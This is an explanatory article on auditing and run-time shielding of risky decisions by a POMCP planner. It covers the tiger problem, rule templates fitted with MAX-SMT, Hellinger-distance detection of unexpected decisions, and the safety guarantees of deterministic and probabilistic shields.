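# Auditing a planner's risky decisions offline or blocking them at run time

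## The planner, its risks and the two places to check them

A planner is a program that chooses actions, one after another, to reach a goal. It might set a warehouse robot's speed or decide when the robot should recharge. It usually works from incomplete information, and it sometimes picks an action that an expert would consider too risky, such as driving at full speed down an aisle that may well be cluttered.

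People who run a planner can study its records for risky decisions afterwards, which may explain its behaviour but doesn't change it. Or they can check each action before it takes effect and block the risky ones. The choice depends on how each approach affects the planner's performance and what grounds it gives for trusting the planner. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) uses one readable rule for both jobs, on a planner whose decisions are unusually hard to inspect.

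### The tiger problem

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with a toy problem that Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman described in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994). An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1, but 15% of the time the roar seems to come from the wrong side. These numbers are from a version by Kaelbling and colleagues (1998), in which the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game begins again.

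The tiger's position is the *state* of the world, which the agent cannot observe. The agent instead has a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states. The belief starts at 50% for each door, and the agent updates it after every roar using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Roars from opposite sides cancel out, so the belief depends only on how many more roars came from one side than the other.

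| Roars heard on the left minus roars on the right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Belief that the tiger is on the right | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 15% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 3.0% | +6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 0.5% | +9.4 |

An agent with only one decision left should open a door if it is more than 90% sure where the treasure is, since the expected reward of opening, 10p − 100(1 − p), exceeds the −1 for listening only when p is above 0.9. With more decisions left, it must also account for the value of hearing another roar.

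A *policy* maps what an agent knows, here its belief, to the action it takes. The *return* measures how well a policy does. It is the total reward from a run, with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, an agent that listens twice and then finds the treasure has a return of −1 − 0.95 + 9.025, or 7.075.

Researchers call a problem of this form a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its definition lists the possible states, actions and observations. It also gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and the reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

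An exact method can find the best policy for the tiger problem. Kaelbling and colleagues give it as a small graph, which amounts to listening until you have heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Anyone can read that policy and argue with it. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required difference grows to five roars and the graph grows with it, but one can still print it out and check it.

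### How POMCP picks an action

Exact methods do not scale to large problems; the largest that Cassandra and colleagues reported solving had 23 states. The planner discussed here, Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), handles far larger ones. Silver and Veness introduced it in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010) and ran it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. POMCP can handle problems this large because it plans while acting, and only for its current situation, instead of working out a whole policy. This is why the literature calls it an "online" planner.

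POMCP stores its belief as a collection of *particles*, each a guess at the true state. If 850 of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left, the belief in that state is 85%. To choose an action, the algorithm draws a particle at random, treats it as the real state, and plays out one possible future in a simulator. The simulator is the only description of the world POMCP needs. It takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward.

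The algorithm repeats this many times and files the results in a tree, whose branches are the sequences of actions and observations that the simulations have passed through. Each branch carries the average return of the simulations that went down it. Within the tree, the next simulation takes the action with the highest value of

V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha)),

where h is the history so far, V(ha) is the average return after taking action a there, and N counts visits. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its size. Once a simulation leaves the tree, a simple rule (often random choice) picks its remaining actions, and the tree gains one new node.

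When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average. It then receives a real observation, keeps the branch of the tree that matches what happened, and discards the rest. It also refreshes its particles by running old ones through the simulator and keeping those whose simulated observation agrees with the real one.

Silver and Veness proved that, given a correct belief and a suitable c, the estimates converge on the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, but a working planner has to stop well before they converge. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, point out that when time or computing power limits the number of particles, the simulations sometimes give a wrong estimate of an action's risk. Suppose the agent has heard one roar on the left, and only five simulations try the right-hand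 door. There is a 44% chance that none of the five starts with the tiger behind that door, in which case opening it looks certain to earn +10. An engineer also has to set c by hand, and a poor setting occasionally leads to the same kind of bad choice.

After such a choice, there is no written policy to consult, because POMCP works out what to do for a given belief only when the agent reaches that belief, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Even the question "why did you open the door instead of listening?" may be unanswerable, because the agent may no longer have the information needed to answer it. Only the *trace* remains, if someone saved one. It is the recorded sequence of the agent's decisions and the beliefs on which it based them.

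### What counts as a risk

In their 2023 article Mazzi and colleagues define the *risk* of an action as

r = Pr(s̄ | b, a),

the probability of reaching an undesired state s̄ after taking action a from belief b. In the tiger problem, the undesired state is coming face to face with the tiger. The risk of opening the right-hand door is therefore just the belief that the tiger is behind it, which is 15% after one roar from the left and 3% after two. Listening carries no risk at all.

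Other problems take a little more arithmetic. One of their examples is a robot that drives along a path whose stretches may be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. At full speed, the risk of a collision is

r = 0.028p₀ + 0.11p₁ + 0.25p₂,

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the believed probabilities of the three conditions and the other numbers are the chances of a crash in each. A robot that puts these probabilities at 80%, 15% and 5% runs a risk of 5.1% if it drives fast. That is slightly too much under the 5% limit which the article uses as an illustration.

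The −100 penalty for the tiger already discourages recklessness, but it fixes the acceptable risk only indirectly. If the penalty were −20, an agent with one decision left should open a door as soon as it is 63% sure, accepting a 37% chance of the tiger. Nobody chose that 37%. It follows from the ratio between three rewards, and in a problem with many steps it may be impossible to work out. Computing the risk separately lets a person set an explicit limit and defend it.

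The definition has two limits. It calculates risk from the planner's belief, so a poor set of particles will make the result wrong. It also covers only one action at a time, and small risks add up over repeated actions. An agent that plays the tiger game ten times, always opening a door at 3% risk, has about a 26% chance of meeting the tiger at least once.

### Auditing and shielding

An *offline audit* examines a policy or its traces outside live operation. It explains or flags decisions but does not change them. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020) present one such method in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*. An expert writes down roughly when an action should occur, a solver fills in the numerical thresholds from the trace, and the audit flags decisions that stray too far from the fitted rule. For example, the expert might learn that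 the agent generally opens a door at 97% confidence but sometimes opened one with no evidence.

An *online shield* checks actions during operation and removes or replaces those it classifies as too risky. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two places to put a shield in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy through trial, error and reward. A *pre-emptive* shield removes unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

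Suppose a tiger agent with a 10% risk limit has heard one roar from the left. Opening the right-hand door carries a 15% risk and opening the left-hand door an 85% risk. A pre-emptive shield removes both actions before the search, so the planner can only listen. A post-posed shield acts after the search. If the planner chooses the right-hand door, the shield replaces that action with listening.

Both designs lead to the same outcome here, but they may not when more actions are available. A planner behind a pre-emptive shield can run all its simulations on the permitted actions and choose the best of them. A post-posed shield has to replace an unsafe action itself, and the basic version in Alshiekh and colleagues picks an arbitrary safe one. They also describe a better version, in which the agent ranks the actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. The post-posed design is attractive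 because it works on a finished policy that nobody can or wants to modify.

The two designs also leave different records. Each substitution by a post-posed shield is an *intervention*, meaning that the shield changes what the policy would have done. A pre-emptive shield may remove an action that the planner would not have taken anyway, so counting its removals overstates how often it changed what the planner did.

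Mazzi and colleagues use a pre-emptive shield, which prunes actions before POMCP begins its simulations. It constrains only the first action of each simulated future, since that is the one the agent is about to take. If the rules forbid every action, the agent takes a default action that the designer has marked as safe. Not every shield has such a fallback. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call a state in which the shield allows no action a "stuck" state, and suggest that a system in one could abort or return control to a person.

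### Two other meanings of "offline" and "online"

Unlike this report, much of the literature on shields uses "offline" and "online" to describe when the safety calculation takes place. Engineers usually compute a shield in advance by analysing every action in every state, which makes it "offline" in that sense. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this work grows exponentially with the dimensions of the state and action spaces, which limits the approach to small environments. An "online" shield instead makes the calculation during operation, and only for situations that the agent is about to reach. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes a shield that does this before the agent arrives at its next decision, so that the agent does not have to wait. Both kinds block actions during operation, so both are online shields as defined above. The shield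 for POMCP combines the two, with thresholds fitted in advance and a risk check at every step.

The other ambiguity is whether a shield protects an agent while it is still learning, guards a policy in use, or does both. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a post-posed shield has to stay on after training, because the agent's final policy may still make unsafe choices even if the agent received a penalty for each one during training.

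### What "trustworthy" can mean

Claims that an audit or a shield makes a planner more trustworthy tend to conflate three things: a bound on risk, a policy that people can understand, and the confidence that people actually have in the system. A bound on risk might guarantee that no action carries more than a 5% chance of a collision, but any such bound rests on assumptions. For example, the bound that Scarbro and colleagues prove for a whole run requires that the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. We can learn how much confidence people have only by asking them or watching what they do.

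Bounded risk, readability and operators' trust can each exist without the others. The policy "open the left-hand door at once" is clear but terrible. A shield might keep risk below a strict limit using a calculation that no operator could follow. Operators may trust a planner because it has been lucky so far. The 2023 article by Mazzi and colleagues addresses bounded risk and readability, with explicit risk limits and rules that fit on a line or two. Its experiments measure how well the rules identify bad decisions and how much return the shielded planner collects, but not whether anyone would, or should, feel more confident.

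### What each check does to the return

An audit does not change a planner's return until someone acts on it. Until then, the planner will keep making the same kinds of mistake. When Mazzi and colleagues introduced their shield in 2021, they contrasted it with the earlier offline procedure, which they wrote could not improve POMCP's performance. That is a little too strong if one counts what people do with the results. An engineer who learns from an audit that c is badly set can correct it, and later runs may well have higher returns, but only after the mistakes in the trace have already happened.

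A shield can raise or lower the return as soon as it first intervenes. With a 10% limit, it replaces opening a door after one roar, which has an average reward of −6.5, with another listen, which has a reward of −1. With a 1% limit, it would also block opening a door after hearing two more roars from one side than the other, which is when the optimal policy opens one. The agent would then meet the tiger less often but listen more, and its average return would be lower than without the shield.

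## How one readable rule serves both uses

Mazzi and colleagues call their method XPOMCP, short for "explainable POMCP". An expert outlines a rule, and a program completes it from a trace. These steps are the same for the audit and the shield, which both start from the finished rule.

### Writing a template

In the tiger problem, an expert knows that the agent should listen until it is reasonably certain where the treasure is, and then open that door. It is harder to say how certain is reasonable. A *rule template* lets the expert write down the part they know and leave the number open. If p_R and p_L are the believed probabilities that the treasure is behind the right-hand and left-hand doors, the template is:

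- listen if and only if p_R ≤ x₁ and p_L ≤ x₂
- open the right-hand door if and only if p_R ≥ x₃
- open the left-hand door if and only if p_L ≥ x₄
- where x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and x₃ > 0.9.

The four x's are free variables, which the program will set. The last line lists *hard requirements*, which the finished rule must meet whatever the trace contains. Two of them express the symmetry between the doors. The requirement that x₃ > 0.9 is a safety limit, since it means that the agent may open a door only when it puts the chance of meeting the tiger below 10%. (The 2023 article describes this as being 90% sure of finding the tiger, which is a slip. In their 2021 paper on shielding, Mazzi and colleagues correctly wrote "treasure".)

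The template language in the 2023 article can connect an action to a condition in three ways: the agent may take the action *only if* the condition holds, it must take the action *if* the condition holds, or both. The tiger template uses both ("if and only if"), so an agent breaks the rule if it opens a door when it is 50% sure or keeps listening when it is 97% sure. A decision that breaks a rule may therefore be too cautious rather than too risky.

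A condition can also contain a good deal of arithmetic. In one of the test problems of Mazzi and colleagues, a robot travels between charging stations, and each stretch of the path has an 80% chance of using up one unit of its battery. The robot fails if the battery runs out anywhere except at a station. When the next station is three stretches away, the chance of reaching it is

0.04b₁ + 0.36b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + … + b₁₀,

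where b₁ is the believed probability that one unit is left, b₂ that two are left, and so on. With one unit, the robot has to cross the first two stretches without using it, which has a probability of 0.2², or 4%. With two units, at least one of the first two stretches has to use nothing, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Three units are always enough. The template is then "recharge if and only if you are at a station and this chance is below u". The expert supplies all of the physics, and only the single number u is left to fit.

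A template covers only what the expert chose to ask about. For the robot that drives along an obstructed path, Mazzi and colleagues wrote a rule for driving at full speed and left out the other two speeds. The rule depends only on the stretch the robot is in, although POMCP plans for the whole path. These choices keep the rule to one line, but they also mean that a sensible planner will sometimes break it for reasons the template leaves out.

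### Filling in the thresholds

For each step of the trace, the program substitutes the recorded belief into every action's rule, which turns each rule into a condition on the unknown thresholds. The rule for the action the agent took should hold at that belief, and the rules for all the other actions should fail. (The pseudocode in the 2023 article reverses this test, but the text has it right.) For example, if the agent listened when p_R was 0.85, then x₁ should be at least 0.85 and x₃ should be above 0.85.

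A trace with thousands of decisions gives thousands of such conditions, and the program has to find thresholds that suit them. This is a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) problem. An SMT solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. The formula combines "and", "or" and "not" with statements from another branch of mathematics, in this case inequalities between real numbers.

Mazzi's doctoral thesis, *Rule-Based Policy Interpretation and Shielding for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning* (2022), describes how such solvers divide the work. One part treats every inequality as a plain statement that is either true or false, and looks for a combination that satisfies the logic. Another part checks the arithmetic. If the logical part has made both "x > 2" and "x < 0" true, the arithmetic part detects the conflict and adds a condition that rules out this pair. The search then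 continues without trying that pair again.

Mazzi and colleagues treat this as a *MAX-SMT* problem, in which a solution must satisfy all of the hard conditions and as many of the soft ones as possible. The expert's requirements are hard, and the conditions that come from the trace are soft. An ordinary SMT solver must satisfy every condition, so a single decision that contradicted the others would leave the problem without a solution.

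To make a condition soft, the program attaches a *dummy variable* to it. It replaces condition r with "l or r", where l is a new true-or-false variable with no other meaning. The solver can always satisfy "l or r" by making l true, but each time this adds a penalty of one. It looks for the thresholds with the lowest total penalty, which are the ones that contradict the fewest conditions.

Often every threshold in a range is equally good. The program then runs a second optimisation to move the thresholds as close as possible to the beliefs in the trace without changing which conditions hold.

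Suppose a trace contained only these five decisions, and we wanted to fit x₃, the confidence needed to open a door:

| Decision in the trace | Condition on x₃ |
|---|---|
| Listened at 50% | x₃ > 0.50 |
| Listened at 85% | x₃ > 0.85 |
| Opened the likelier door at 97.2% | x₃ ≤ 0.972 |
| Opened the likelier door at 96.6% | x₃ ≤ 0.966 |
| Opened the likelier door at 85% | x₃ ≤ 0.85 |

The last condition conflicts with the expert's requirement that x₃ > 0.9, so the solver must drop it, which adds a penalty of one. Any x₃ above 0.9 and up to 0.966 satisfies the other conditions. The second optimisation picks 0.966, the lowest confidence at which the agent opened a door without breaking the rule.

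Fitting a rule to 1,000 games of the tiger problem took less than 15 seconds on a laptop, compared with an average of 158 seconds for POMCP to play them. Fitting a rule to a trace of 3,500 speed decisions took about 70 seconds. In theory, fitting could be very slow, because MAX-SMT is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and the number of dummy variables grows with the length of the trace. But there are only a few thresholds to set, and many steps in a trace have nearly the same belief, so the solver can discard most of those steps as redundant.

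### Why the trace may contain mistakes

The method can learn a safety rule from a planner that makes unsafe decisions, for two reasons. The first is that a mistake only adds to the cost. It can't move a threshold unless enough other decisions support the same change, so occasional errors have little effect.

That does not help if errors are common. Without the requirement that x₃ > 0.9, the small trace above would have one decision for opening at 85% and one against. One more opening at 85% would lower the threshold to 0.85, and the rule would then allow a 15% chance of meeting the tiger. The hard requirement prevents this however many bad decisions the trace contains, but the expert has to supply it because nothing in the trace shows that it is missing.

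Both reasons matter in the tiger trace that Mazzi and colleagues examine most closely. They produced it by setting POMCP's exploration constant c to 40, when the proper value is 110. The fitted rule was:

- listen if and only if p_R and p_L are both at most 0.847
- open a door if and only if the treasure is behind it with a probability of at least 0.966.

Anyone can read this rule, and it is close to the optimal policy of waiting until one side is two roars ahead. However, it does not describe the planner's behaviour very well, since 1,058 of the 2,659 decisions in the trace (40%) broke it. A rule is fitted to the planner's behaviour subject to the expert's demands, so when a planner behaves badly enough, those demands determine much of the rule.

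The errors also had some effect on the threshold for listening. POMCP's particles only approximate the exact belief of 85% after one roar, so the recorded value varies a little from game to game, and a threshold of 0.847 is slightly too low to cover every case. In one recorded step, the agent broke the rule by listening at 0.8471. The solver would have raised the threshold to include such steps if that had lowered the total penalty. It didn't, so the agent must have opened a door at least as often at about the same belief, and a higher threshold would have conflicted with those openings.

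Mazzi and colleagues note that the rule does not describe how to act between 0.847 and 0.966 because, they explain, the trace contains no beliefs in this gap. The supplement to their earlier paper lists two, the listen at 0.8471 and a door opened at 0.860. But most of the gap must be empty, because a second roar from the same side takes the belief straight from about 85% to about 97%.

Gaps are a bigger problem when the planner can reach a wide range of beliefs and the trace misses the informative ones. The standard method uses whatever trace it receives. Mazzi proposes an extension, Active XPOMCP, which steers the planner towards unvisited beliefs that would help locate the threshold.

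### Telling small violations from unexpected decisions

An auditor who looked into all 1,058 violations would waste a lot of time on cases like the listen at 0.8471. Mazzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of violation. Some arise because a short rule only approximates a complicated policy, and these should fall close to the rule's boundary. Others, which they call *unexpected decisions*, are real departures from what the expert expected and should fall further away.

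To separate the two, the method needs a way to measure the distance between beliefs. It uses the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two beliefs give to state i. The result is 0 if the beliefs are identical and 1 if they have no possible state in common.

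Because the formula compares square roots, it gives more weight to a change in a small probability than to an equal change in a large one. The distance is about 0.10 both from 50% to 64% confidence and from 96.6% to 89.7%, although the second change is only half as many percentage points. This suits a safety rule quite well, since the second change roughly triples the chance of meeting the tiger.

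The test for an unexpected decision works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random beliefs that satisfy the rule. These are the rule's *representatives*.
2. For each decision that breaks the rule, calculate the distance from its belief to every representative, and keep the smallest.
3. Flag the decision if this distance is at least τ, the *tolerance*.

The smallest distance to a representative can't be less than the true distance to the nearest acceptable belief, so any inaccuracy makes the test stricter. With two doors, 1,000 representatives cover the possibilities so densely that the inaccuracy is negligible. In a problem with many more states, the same number would be spread more thinly.

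In the trace with c = 40, the violations fall into three groups, with distances near 0, around 0.15 and around 0.4, so the trivial violations are easy to separate from the rest. With a tolerance of 0.045, the audit flagged 637 decisions and did not flag the other 421. The groups are this distinct because an agent in the tiger problem commonly reaches only a few beliefs. In the driving problem the distances are more evenly spread, and Mazzi and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.1 by looking at them.

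### Turning the rule into a shield

The shield uses the same rule and the same representatives. Before each search, it checks every action against the current belief and draws up a list of legal ones. An action is legal if it meets any of three conditions:

- it has no rule
- the current belief satisfies its rule
- the current belief breaks its rule, but is within the tolerance of at least one representative.

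If no action qualifies, the list contains only the default safe action, which is listening in the tiger problem. Mazzi and colleagues think most problems have a similar action, such as waiting to gather more data or taking a low-risk, low-reward action. The method doesn't work for problems where the designer can't name one.

POMCP then chooses among the legal actions as usual. The shield needs to list them only once per decision, because the belief doesn't change until the next real observation. This takes very little time, and the search may finish sooner because it has fewer actions to try.

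Since an action without a rule is always legal, an expert can shield one dangerous action without writing rules for the others. The shield for the driving robot, for example, restricts only full speed. The expert doesn't have to describe the whole policy, but the shield won't block any other kind of bad decision.

The tolerance serves a different purpose in a shield than in an audit. Mazzi and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows high speed when the risk of collision is below 5%. A shield should stop the robot from driving fast at a risk of 40%, but at 5.2% the planner may have a good reason that the template leaves out. The tolerance also helps with beliefs that never came up in the trace, where the fitted threshold is partly a guess.

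The drawback is that the tolerance can permit actions that violate the expert's own limit. All of the shielding experiments use a tolerance of 0.10. Under the tiger rule above, this allows the agent to open a door once its confidence reaches about 89.7%, slightly below the 90% that the template set as a hard requirement. This makes no practical difference here, because the agent's belief jumps over that region. In a problem where beliefs change gradually, the planner could act on the wrong side of the limit.

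#### Only the first action

The shield restricts only the first action of each simulated future. The rules apply to beliefs, but each simulation treats a single particle as the true state, so after the first step there is no belief to check the rules against.

The planner therefore simulates the future as if the shield applied only to the first action. Suppose a robot has to choose between two routes, and one is attractive only if the robot can drive it at full speed. In the simulations, it can. When the real robot gets there, the shield may hold it to a lower speed, and the other route would have been better. The robot will plan again from where it is, but it will already have made the wrong turn.

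For the same reason, the shield doesn't steer the agent away from situations where every option is bad. An expert can make up for this by building the look-ahead into the template, as in the battery rule, whose condition is the chance of reaching the next station.

Mazzi and colleagues write that the battery shield forces the robot to recharge when its chance of success is too low, but the procedure described above can only remove an action whose own rule fails. At a low battery level, the recharging rule is satisfied and driving on has no rule, so both actions are legal. To force a recharge, the shield would also have to remove driving on, and the article does not explicitly describe that step.

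### Two bad decisions in the tiger game

With c set to 40, the planner sometimes opened a door before hearing anything, at a belief of 50%, or after a single roar, at a belief of about 85%. The same rule and distances apply to both decisions, first in an audit and then in a shield.

The nearest belief at which the rule allows the agent to open a door is 96.6%, which leaves 3.4% for the other side. For the decision at 50%, the distance is

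(1/√2) √( (√0.5 − √0.966)² + (√0.5 − √0.034)² ) = 0.418.

The same calculation gives 0.150 for the decision at 85%. Both values are well above the tolerance of 0.045, so the audit flags both decisions. For each, the program prints the run, step, action, belief and distance.

This output shows an engineer that the planner sometimes opens a door with no evidence, which is bizarre, and sometimes opens one after a single roar when it should wait for two, which looks more like acting too soon. The distances rank these errors in a sensible order. That order also matches the stakes in this case, since the average reward for opening a door is −45 at 50% and −6.5 at 85%. But the formula doesn't take rewards into account, so the order may not match the stakes in other problems.

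Suppose the engineer installs the rule as a shield, with the tolerance of 0.10, and runs the same faulty planner again. The table shows how far each action is from satisfying its rule as evidence builds that the treasure is on the right.

| Belief that the treasure is on the right | Open right | Listen | Open left | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.418 | satisfies rule | 0.418 | listen |
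| 85% | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.670 | listen |
| 97% | satisfies rule | 0.161 | 0.805 | open right |

At a belief of 50%, the shield removes both doors before the search begins, so the planner can only listen. After one roar, listening breaks its rule by 0.003, which is within the tolerance, but opening the right-hand door still breaks its rule by more than the tolerance, so the agent listens again. If the next roar comes from the same side, its belief reaches 97%, and it opens the door.

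The tolerance has to fall in the right range for this to work. If it were 0.16, opening a door after one roar would be legal, and the shield would no longer prevent one of the two mistakes. If it were zero, no action would be legal at 85%, and the agent would still listen only because listening is the designated safe action.

At each of these beliefs, the shield leaves exactly one legal action. POMCP still runs its simulations, but the rule alone determines the policy, which is optimal in this case. Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can perfectly recreate the correct policy in the tiger problem and that this is hard to achieve in real problems. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it provides little evidence of how well a shield and a planner work together when each makes some of the decisions.

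### A statement for a person, or a different action

Both uses share a rule, a distance and a tolerance, but they differ in what happens to the result. An audit produces a statement such as "the agent opened the left-hand door when it was 50% sure that the treasure was there". Someone then has to decide what is wrong, and the planner may not be at fault.

Mazzi and colleagues give the example of an expert who gets a template backwards and writes that the robot should drive fast when it is confident that the way ahead is very hard to navigate. The audit then flags many decisions. In the worst of them, the robot drove fast while 99% confident that the path was uncluttered. Any expert who reads that will see that the mistake is in the template, and can correct it and fit it again. If the template is sound, the expert can look for the cause in the planner. The paper lists a badly set parameter,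 too few simulations and a wrong model of the environment as possible causes.

A shield changes the robot's action before anyone can object. A shield built from the backwards template would stop the robot from driving fast on clear paths and might let it drive fast on cluttered ones. In an audit, the same mistake would only produce a puzzling report, so it makes sense to audit with a rule before shielding with it. Mazzi and colleagues did roughly this in 2021, when they built their shields from rules that had already proved to be good explanations of the planner.

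A shield also does not fix the fault. The tiger agent behind the shield listens at 50% and again at 85%, and its trace does not show that it would have opened a door without the shield. An audit of that trace with the same rule and tolerance would find no unexpected decisions, even though c is still set to 40.

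## What can be proved about an audit and about a shield

Shields that engineers derive from a model of the environment, without using traces of the planner's past behavior, have the strongest guarantees. Rules fitted to such traces have weaker ones. An audit can settle some questions completely, but which ones depends on whether the auditor examines traces or a model.

### A game against the environment

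Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their shield with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The tank must never overflow or run dry. A learning program tries to run the tank on as little energy as possible, and the shield has to stop it from breaking these rules.

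The shield is computed from a game between the program and its environment. At each step, the environment chooses what the water does and the program chooses what to do with the valve. The program loses if it ever breaks a rule. The environment can make any move the model allows, however unlikely, so the program needs a strategy that works against all of them. An algorithm then finds the *winning region*, the set of positions from which the program can guarantee that it never loses. Most of the tank game's 602 positions are in this region.

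The shield allows an action only if every possible response leaves the program inside the winning region. For example, it does not let the program open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of the fastest inflow add 6 litres, which would take the tank from 94 litres to the forbidden 100.

The proof of *correctness* is short. Every position in the winning region has at least one action that is sure to keep the game in the region, since otherwise the program could not be certain of avoiding a loss from that position. If the game starts in the region, the shield therefore always has an action to allow, and every allowed action leads to another position in the region. The proof makes no assumption about how the program chooses, so it applies equally to a well-trained policy and a random one.

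Alshiekh and colleagues also prove *minimal interference*, which means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the environment has some sequence of moves that would lead to a violation whatever the program did next. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment in which each of those moves has a positive probability. This environment fits both the model and all observations so far, so it could be the real one. In that case, allowing the action would create a chance of a violation that the shield could not remove later.

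Both results depend on the model being conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do. The model can be coarse, and it needs no probabilities or rewards. But the shield's interference is minimal only relative to that model. If the inflow never really exceeded 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, and a shield built for 2 litres per second would still forbid it. Underestimating the inflow is worse. If it can reach 3 litres per second, the proof no longer applies to the tank, because it covers only environments that behave as the model allows.

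### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield that blocked every action with any chance of harm would be far too strict for the driving robot. Mazzi and colleagues point out that only the slowest speed guarantees that the robot never collides, and full speed carries a 2.8% risk even on a clear stretch. The shield would therefore keep the robot at its slowest speed along the whole path.

A *probabilistic* shield calculates the risk of each action and compares it with a limit. If the agent can see the state s, the risk of action a over the next h steps is

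risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching it. The last term is 1 if s′ is unsafe. It is 0 if s′ is safe and no steps remain, and otherwise it is the risk of the safest action available in s′.

Take the battery robot, and suppose it knows that it has two units left and that the next station is three stretches away. If it drives on, there is an 80% chance that it will have one unit for the last two stretches, and it then has an 80% chance of running out before the station. There is a 20% chance that it will still have two units, which is enough. The risk is therefore

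0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64.

This agrees with the 36% chance of success in the battery template, which the expert had to work out by hand. A shield with a 5% limit would stop the robot from driving on and leave it to recharge. The shield needs no special rule for recharging because the formula already accounts for later steps.

However, the formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after this step, and the shield does not make it do so. The agent can take another risk just below the limit at the next step, and again at the one after. Scarbro and colleagues prove that with a limit of λ on every action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

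1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

as long as the agent starts safe and never gets stuck. With a limit of 5%, this bound is 40% for ten steps and 79% for thirty. To keep it below 5% for thirty steps, the designer would have to set the limit at about 0.17%. Looking further ahead when calculating the risk does not improve the bound, although it may make a particular system safer.

Other shields use a relative limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes one that compares each action with the safest available. This shield always leaves the agent at least one action, but it may allow very dangerous ones. If it permits up to twice the lowest available risk, and the safest action has a 40% risk, it allows an action with an 80% risk. Scarbro and colleagues use an absolute limit for this reason and accept that it can produce stuck states. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning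 MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two limits. Its shield applies an absolute limit, but where no action meets it, the shield allows the safest action and those close to it in risk. This shield also ignores the risk that the agent has already taken to reach its present state.

#### Why a probabilistic shield can't have both properties

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a probabilistic limit and leave every safe policy alone. Their proof rests on a small example, which is essentially this: a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless exit and a fatal one. The agent is allowed a 50% chance of dying.

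A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one of the two rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to die. When an agent in the left-hand room heads for the fatal exit, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done in the right-hand room. If the shield allows the fatal exit in both rooms, a policy that takes it in both will break the limit. If it blocks the exit in either room, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

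A designer can still fix in advance which of the two policies to allow. The shield is then safe, but permitting anything more would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues describe how to approach such a shield by building one gradually from recorded histories and actions, such as a log file. The shield permits more as the log grows, but it is safe at every stage because the guarantee comes from the model. They say its main weakness is the large number of records it can require. XPOMCP also builds its shield from records, but it uses them to set the thresholds.

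#### Getting the probabilities right

A shield of this kind needs accurate probabilities as well as a complete list of what can happen. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* looks only a limited number of steps ahead, both because small errors in the probabilities may accumulate over time and because, over an unlimited future, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does.

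Designers often have to estimate the probabilities from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields which treat such estimates as exact can violate their safety limits. The paper's shield uses a set of models consistent with the data and blocks any policy that would be unsafe in the worst of them. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the data improve.

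### When the agent can't see the state

The results so far assume that the shield knows the state. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, extend winning regions to agents that have only a belief about the state. They ask whether the agent has a policy that never enters a bad state and reaches a goal with probability 1.

To decide whether to allow an action, the shield needs only the *belief support*, the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero, and not the probabilities themselves. Junges and colleagues use the fact that if two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is. When no risk is acceptable, a one-in-a-million chance of being next to a cliff matters as much as an even chance. A winning region is therefore a collection of supports, and the shield allows an action only if every support that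 could result from it is in the collection.

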